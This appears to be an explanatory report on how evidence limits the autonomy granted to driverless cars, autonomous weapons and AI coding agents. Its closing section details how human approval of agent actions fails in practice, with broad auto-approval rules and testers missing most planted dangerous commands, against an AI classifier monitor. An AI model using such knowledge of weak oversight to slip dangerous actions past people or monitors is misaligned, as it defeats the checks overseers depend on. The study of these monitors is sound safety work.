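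A low crash rate with human drivers supervising is poor evidence that the cars would be safe without them. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and the drivers correct 99 out of 100 of them. The cars will crash once every million miles, but without the drivers they would crash once every 10,000 miles. The supervised crash rate would be the same if the software made a mistake only once every million miles and the drivers never corrected any. To tell these cases apart, an assessor has to know how often drivers step in and what would have happened if they hadn't, which Waymo tried to establish with simulations.

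Tesla's figures for supervised driving are also disputed. The company advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blogger critical of Tesla argues that its methods understate crashes, and that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Part of the rise may come from a shift towards city streets, which are harder to drive on than highways.

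Tesla began a paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. On 3 September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the data behind Tesla's certification of the car, including Tesla's judgement that some federal safety standards do not apply to it. In October NHTSA also began evaluating a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

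Tesla has answered 21 questions from the regulator, but the public version of its reply contains no information (*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, Rivers, 2026). The company still hopes to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026 (*Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe*, Claims Journal, 2026). Outsiders cannot check Tesla's driverless cars the way they can check Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues excluded every company except Waymo from their comparison with human drivers because the others publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares types of crash, but it cannot show whether the cars crash too often.

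Tesla did not have to prove publicly that its cars drove safely before it removed the driver. Its service began when Texas required no permit for driverless cars. A 2025 state law introduced one, but the permit rests largely on the company's own statements. Tesla may have good private evidence that its cars are safe. If it does not, it put them into service without verifying them.

### Who has to prove what

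US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well a computer drives. States decide whether a driverless car may operate, so a company can face very different demands in Texas and California. Governments outside the US more often review the evidence before they allow a car on the road.

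| Place | Who decides before driverless use | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer | That the vehicle meets equipment standards |
| California | Two state agencies | A defined operating domain, certified testing and a passenger safety plan |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Absence of unreasonable risk, through documents, audits and tests |
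| Britain | The transport ministry, under the 2024 Act | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |
| China | City and national authorities, in stages | A record of earlier testing, then trial operation |

United Nations Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a person stays ready to take over. A separate European Union regulation of 2022 covers fully driverless vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both regulations define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. But only the European regulation ties the acceptable risk to the system's operating domain, which matters because human drivers crash more on some roads than on others. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules has since drafted a broader regulation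 for automated driving, which would require manufacturers to provide a safety case.

The European regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing directly that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. That is almost three times Waymo's total mileage. European authorities therefore have to rely on audits and simulation when they approve a new system, as American companies do when they approve their own.

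Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver. Waymo's human benchmark, by contrast, includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Parliament's standard is sensible but hard to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and has allowed for earlier pilot services.

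China's national trial rules of 2021 require a company to complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road tests in the relevant area, without breaking traffic laws or causing an accident, before it can carry passengers on a trial basis. Passing shows that the car can cope with ordinary traffic there, but by the rule of three, 1,000 kilometres without a crash rules out only crash rates above one in about 330 kilometres. The safety of the passenger trials therefore depends on the human supervisors and restrictions that remain. Cities decide when to relax these. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, already runs robotaxis in Wuhan and other cities (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

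All these systems depend on companies to supply honest data. The British Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

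## How do armed forces decide what a weapon may do by itself?

An armed force tests its own weapons, decides whether the evidence is good enough and then uses them, mostly in secret. Outsiders can read some of the rules for autonomous weapons but seldom see how officials apply them. The best-known rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

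### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, an *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole type. A missile that homes in on the tank a soldier picked is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

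This classification depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some weapons could act fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. These weapons are given less autonomy than they are capable of, but the reason could be law, military custom or a lack of evidence.

Both kinds of weapon must go through verification, validation and realistic testing, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and completes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop or ask the operator. The limits on time and area are a military version of an operating domain. After the first operational tests, engineers must test any change to the software to confirm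 that critical safety features still work.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it has an under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun and a drone swarm pose different risks. But the public cannot compare the standard of proof with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

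Designers must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". A person need not approve every shot, although people often think the policy requires this. A commander might comply by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Scharre (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept the phrase about human judgment when it revised the policy, and that American diplomats had long relied on it at the United Nations. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and NATO's wording is similarly loose.

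### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops use it. They check the design, the test plans or results, and the legal review. Developers need new approval if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. But many weapons are exempt, and the directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

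| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator picked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship or a base | No, because it defends against sudden or massed attack |
| Supervised system that protects an uncrewed boat from other machines | No, under an exemption added in 2023 |
| Some forms of jamming against equipment | No, because the force is neither lethal nor physical |
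| Gun that selects and shoots people approaching a base, even under supervision | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes |

In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The weapon must still be tested, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that the tests were good enough.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the review has ever held back a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon was both autonomous and lethal enough to require the review, or officials had granted waivers. Developers may also avoid designs that would trigger the review, so it could limit autonomy without officials refusing any weapon.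 DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found it still largely silent. The directive is therefore weak evidence that verification limits autonomy. It requires evidence before permission, but the public record contains no weapon that officials first refused and then approved after receiving better evidence.

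The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and standard test methods, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could shorten testing and put American and allied troops at risk.

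### Why old defensive weapons got wide authority

The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can search for an incoming missile, track it and open fire without a further order, since 1980. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds, which would leave a sailor almost no time to judge the target and give an order.

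The task is also narrow. Phalanx searches for small, fast objects heading for the ship, and few other things at sea fit that description. The crew turn on the automatic mode when they expect an attack and can switch it off. If the gun doesn't fire, the missile may kill people on board, so an imperfect gun is better than none. The same reasoning helped Garmin's emergency landing system get approved.

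A weapon limited to a narrow task can still fire at the wrong target when its surroundings change. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse enemy missiles. On radar the cloud looked like a threat, so the Phalanx gun on USS *Jarrett* fired at it, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody was hurt.

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, links radars, computers and missiles that can hit aircraft far beyond the horizon. The crew choose how much to automate and write rules in advance for which speeds, heights and directions count as a threat. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that fits those rules unless somebody intervenes. Crews reserve this setting for attacks too fast or too large to handle by hand, partly because airliners may be within range.

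Human control did not prevent the worst accident involving Aegis. In 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them.

### What went wrong with Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The computer had classified the jet as a missile designed to attack radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

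Operators were supposed to catch such errors. The British inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of the equipment it needed to check with others. In the F/A-18 case, Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was set to fire automatically, and the system launched without anyone ordering it to fire.

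In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. The army had also prepared for heavy missile attacks, so it ran the system largely on automatic. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

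The board noted that batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could cause deaths. If one observation in a million ended in a mistaken launch, three million observations would produce about three such launches. By the rule of three, ruling out that error rate would take three million realistic observations without a mistake, far more than any exercise provides. But the army already had evidence, from fewer observations, that its identification equipment was unreliable, and it did not act on that evidence.

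The board recommended that operators take back more control, so autonomy fell after evidence of danger, as the thesis predicts. However, the evidence that persuaded the army was the deaths of three airmen, not the results of its exercises.

### Why weapons are harder to assure than cars

An enemy will study a weapon to find the rare input that fools it, whereas other drivers do not usually look for ways to make a driverless car crash. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a sensor that engineers had trained for several days to detect approaching US Marines. The Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The sensor detected none of them, because it had learned to recognise people walking.

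Testers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next enemy would try something else. A failure rate measured before the war covers only the tactics that testers thought of. This is why the directive requires a new review when expected countermeasures change, and why testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly. Rapid reprogramming helps against new tactics, but each update makes earlier test results weaker evidence of how the weapon will behave.

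Waymo collected 271 million driverless miles by running an ordinary taxi service. An army at peace has no comparable source of data. Missiles are expensive, so it can test-fire only a limited number, and it may have no recent recordings of the enemy's newest equipment. Thirty realistic trials without a wrongful attack rule out only wrongful-attack rates above about 10%. Simulation can supply many more trials, but its engineers have to guess how the enemy will behave.

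Armed forces also learn less from a weapon's failures than car companies learn from crashes. After a crash, a car company can study the car's recordings, recall the fleet and compensate the victim. A munition destroys itself and often its sensors, and the only witnesses to a mistake may be dead or on the enemy's side. An army also cannot deliberately expose civilians to an unproven weapon to learn how often it makes mistakes.

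Official advisers have asked for better testing methods for years. In 2016 the Defense Science Board recommended a new approach to testing software that learns and adapts. In 2023 *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, a National Academies report, found that the Air Force still lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing AI and called for testing to continue throughout a system's life. The Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on AI and autonomy in late 2024, a few months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half.

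*Technology Horizons*, the 2010 Air Force report, identified this gap as the main technical barrier. The later studies support its claim that testing methods were inadequate, but they do not establish that weapons would have received more autonomy with better methods.

### The pressure from Ukraine

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions in Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, so engineers added autonomous terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

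Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of about seven drones per hit without the guidance and between one and two with it. These are battlefield estimates, not results of controlled trials, but even half that improvement would matter to an army short of pilots.

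Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person chose the target. It also requires less evidence than one that finds its own targets. If the guidance fails, the drone will usually miss, as it probably would have done without the software. The more serious danger is that it loses its target and locks on to something else nearby, which may be another military vehicle on an open battlefield or a bus in a town.

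War also speeds up verification. From thousands of flights, engineers quickly learn whether an update helps against real jamming, which a test range can only imitate. But units keep better records of hits on enemy vehicles than of mistaken attacks, so this evidence is more useful for judging effectiveness than safety. Armies can also sometimes counter jamming without giving drones more autonomy. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and can't be jammed, though it limits range and can snag.

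American leaders have concluded that they need more autonomous systems soon. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group was set to rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* also quotes her warning that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators that month that policy would have to allow for different levels of risk and change more often. His examples included clearing mines and intercepting missiles in space.

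Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. An internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a deadline does not lower the standard of proof, but it makes waiting for evidence harder for the officials who have to meet it. These officials also face obstacles besides verification. In an August 2026 paper, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study of the full range of barriers that slow military AI.

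### AI targeting in Iran and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven uses AI to combine intelligence and help staff identify and prioritise targets.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The real time may have been longer, because planners could have prepared many of the targets before the war. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total how carefully anyone checked a particular strike.

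One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so AI's role in the strike, if any, is unknown. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had contributed to the strike.

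Maven helps people choose targets, but people decide whether to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon and the directive's review of such weapons does not apply. The distinction also matters for blame. If the intelligence wrongly listed the school as a military building, software could have worked as designed and still contributed to the deaths. Testing the software against its requirements would not have revealed the error, but checking the entry against recent images might have.

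The formal distinction is less reassuring if the people who approve targets do not have time to check them, because officials could then keep a human nominally in charge while the software in effect chose what to attack. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

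### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before the Iran war. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the department's AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

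Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be vital to national defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough for them and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. He opposed domestic mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. On weapons, then, Anthropic argued that verification should limit autonomy, and left open the possibility of changing its position if the evidence improved.

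Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the supplier or the government may decide what the military does with a model it has bought. The Pentagon did not publicly argue that the models were reliable enough, and its spokesman said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic said the compromise wording it received would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will", while Hegseth called the company's position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", according to Good Morning America.

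On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a government can reject a supplier's conditions and still impose strict ones of its own. June's presidential memorandum nevertheless directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system on which troops depend.

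In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither court decided whether AI models are reliable enough to control weapons.

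### Should some decisions stay human however good the machine is?

Some people would forbid a machine to kill even if engineers proved that it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Don Beyer, who sponsored a bipartisan bill in July 2026 to write human oversight into federal law, said no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) also reports that a coalition of faith leaders asked Congress in April to require meaningful human control.

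Christof Heyns, a lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, defended this view in 2013 by appealing to dignity. He argued that a person should not die because of a calculation by something that cannot understand what a life is worth. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument was about responsibility. If a machine does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, he wrote, it may be unfair to blame the commander or the programmer, who neither intended nor foresaw it, and pointless to punish the machine.

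The legal objection is closer to a verification problem. Under the law of war, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Engineers can test whether software tells a tank from a bus, but they can't easily test how well it judges whether civilian harm would be excessive, because experienced officers may disagree and there is no agreed list of correct answers.

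The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge, while a machine need not fire first to protect itself. If a machine killed fewer civilians, keeping a human in charge would mean more civilian deaths, and the victims might not think that human control had protected their dignity. A human decision killed the people aboard the Iranian airliner in 1988. Defenders of autonomy add that a shell or bomb does not understand the value of life either, and that the commander who releases an autonomous weapon can answer for that decision.

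This reply is persuasive where the machine has a real advantage, but nobody has yet shown one for weapons that choose human targets in a city. It also doesn't fully answer Heyns, who objected to how the decision is made as well as to its result. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross separated the two concerns by proposing one ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and another on those that target people. Better verification could exempt a weapon from the first ban but not from the second.

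American policy does not include the second ban, but the directive requires senior review for autonomous weapons that attack people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban for ethical reasons.

### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement supporting a move to negotiations. That November, a General Assembly committee backed further work towards an agreement by 156 votes to 5; the United States and Russia voted against. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, explains why that now looks unlikely.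 A Russian diplomat told the UN in 2023 that his country's priorities were "somewhat different" from human control, and in early 2026 China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI.

The American and Chinese leaders have since made broader statements. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement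 released after the talks contained that agreement.

Each government would also find it hard to check whether the other was keeping such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator to choose its target may look the same as one that chooses its own. The difference may be a software setting that a unit can change in minutes.

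## What limits the autonomy that AI agents are given?

Users can often switch an AI agent from asking before it acts to acting alone by changing a single setting, without a regulator's approval. The company that supplies the agent can count how often people change this setting, and there are some measurements of how much autonomy people allow agents in practice. For airliners, cars and weapons, outsiders mostly have to infer from rules and permits how much autonomy institutions allow.

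### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer. The second is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that thousands of customers built on Anthropic's models. It covers more kinds of work, but the researchers could not link one action to the next. For privacy reasons, they could not read either set of records themselves, so they had Claude classify them.

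The researchers timed each Claude Code run from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, but the longest runs grew quickly. The length that only one run in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months.

The increase was smooth, whereas better models would be expected to cause a jump with each new release. Anthropic concluded that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The smoothness alone is weak evidence, because users take time to switch to a new model and learn what it can do. Stronger evidence came after mid-January, when the longest runs became somewhat shorter although the models had not become less capable. Anthropic suspects that the mix of sessions changed as the number of users doubled between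 January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Among the company's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Capability and autonomy rose together, so these figures cannot separate the two.

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This is roughly what we would expect if verification limits autonomy, provided a user's own experience counts as evidence. By the rule of three, 50 sessions without a serious error rule out an error rate above 6% per session, and 750 rule out a rate above 0.4%. But users who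 distrusted the agent may have quit before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their mind. Others may have turned on automatic approval because they were tired of the requests.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. People's reasons for interrupting only partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue by themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering. Someone who steers an agent closely might still miss a dangerous command.

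### The deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term *deployment overhang* for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. In the notation used earlier, A is below C. The longest runs in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes. For comparison, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a *time horizon* of nearly five hours. This means the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled human that long. METR has since measured much longer time horizons for newer models.

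The difference between five hours and 45 minutes does not measure the overhang, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly. METR's five hours are the time a person would need to do the work, while the 45 minutes are the time Claude runs. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, it does seven and a half hours of human work in a 45-minute run, which is more than METR's five hours, so there is no overhang.

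METR's figure also describes tasks that the model fails half the time, in tests where failure has no consequences. A programmer working on a real project may want a 99% success rate, which the model would reach only on much shorter tasks. And many runs are short because people ask for small things, such as renaming a variable.

Some overhang probably exists. Experienced users gave Claude Code full automatic approval about twice as often as new users did, and they are unlikely to have all had better models. But A can be below C for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a default setting that nobody bothers to change. The thesis is right only if people limit autonomy because they cannot tell whether the agent's work is good.

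### Why software came first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. Finance, sales, customer service and several other fields each made up no more than a few percent. This somewhat overstates software's share, because the sample counts actions and a coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times. The title of The Decoder's article, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates it further, since about half of the actions were outside software.

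Easy checking is a plausible reason for the lead. A programmer who asks an agent to speed up a function can run the existing tests in seconds, read a list of the changed lines, and restore the previous version with one command if something is wrong. Tests make checking easier, and version history limits the harm of a mistake, so it is sensible to delegate with less evidence that the agent is reliable. Anthropic contrasts this with law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output may take considerable effort. A doctor checking a proposed diagnosis may have to examine the patient again and then wait weeks to see whether the treatment works.

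The models may also have been better at programming, and it is easier to train a capable model when its work is easily checked. A developer can let a model attempt thousands of programming problems, run the tests automatically and reward the solutions that pass. This is harder to do with diagnoses. Programmers also built the agents, and naturally built them for their own work first.

The sample contains a little evidence from medicine and finance. Claude rated the actions for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and only 3.2 for autonomy, as one would expect if people were cautious where mistakes matter. But trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, so people do not withhold autonomy from all financial agents. A trader soon sees the profit or loss and usually bears it alone, whereas a clinic's mistake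 harms somebody else. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it treats the ratings as rough comparisons.

Most of the autonomy in the sample needed little proof to justify it. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, but that figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

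However, people were involved less often in more complex work. They took some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If the ability to check work limited autonomy, we would expect people to supervise more closely where mistakes are harder to see. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users. The first part resembles a prediction of Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model, in which delegation continues after checking becomes too expensive.

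### What a person's approval is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of sessions began with these requests switched off altogether. About half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had also written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because the agent can write the program itself.

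A 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users are also more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes choices that the user is likely to have opinions about, while a request to run a command may come after dozens of similar requests that afternoon.

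To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%.

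Anthropic then gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action in place of the user. The classifier is supposed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Readers can calculate from the published totals how often the classifier and the users agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
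|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it chose what to test and what to publish. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. Judging the classifier fairly would also require its rate of false alarms, since a check that blocked every command would stop 100% of the dangerous ones. But the gap is so large that the main result probably holds. Even if programmers stopped dangerous commands three times as often on their own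 projects, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half the share the classifier stopped.

Having a person in the loop therefore does not prove that anyone has verified anything. In most of these sessions a person formally approved the dangerous command, and a record of the session would show that approval. The model by Huang and colleagues predicts this kind of behaviour from workers who gain little by checking, and the testers had little to gain.

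This also changes what the February figures mean. A user who approves every request without reading it has already given the agent nearly full autonomy, perhaps without deciding to. When that user later switches the requests off, the measured autonomy jumps, but the agent can do little more than before. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% probably came from users who had learned what the agent does well, and some came from users who had been approving requests out of habit. The data don't show how much each contributed.

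On 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the following week. This partly fits the thesis, because the company collected evidence before granting more autonomy. But its standard was that auto mode should be at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, and the average user turned out to be a very weak safeguard. Out of 10,000 dangerous commands like those in the study, the testers would let through about 8,640 and the classifier about 1,100, which is far fewer but still a lot. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the live systems that customers use.

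The new default gives agents more autonomy with some users and less with others. It removes a real check if a programmer used to read each request, but adds one if the programmer had switched the requests off and now accepts auto mode. The added check is itself an AI system, however, and may share some weaknesses with the agent it supervises.

### What companies say they allow

Companies have more to lose than a single programmer, and there are signs that they became more cautious in the summer of 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, regularly surveys companies about how they test their agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a fall from 75% in July to 56% in August in the share of companies that either already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or are building systems to allow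 it within a year. These percentages exclude companies without autonomous agents, which the full August results include.

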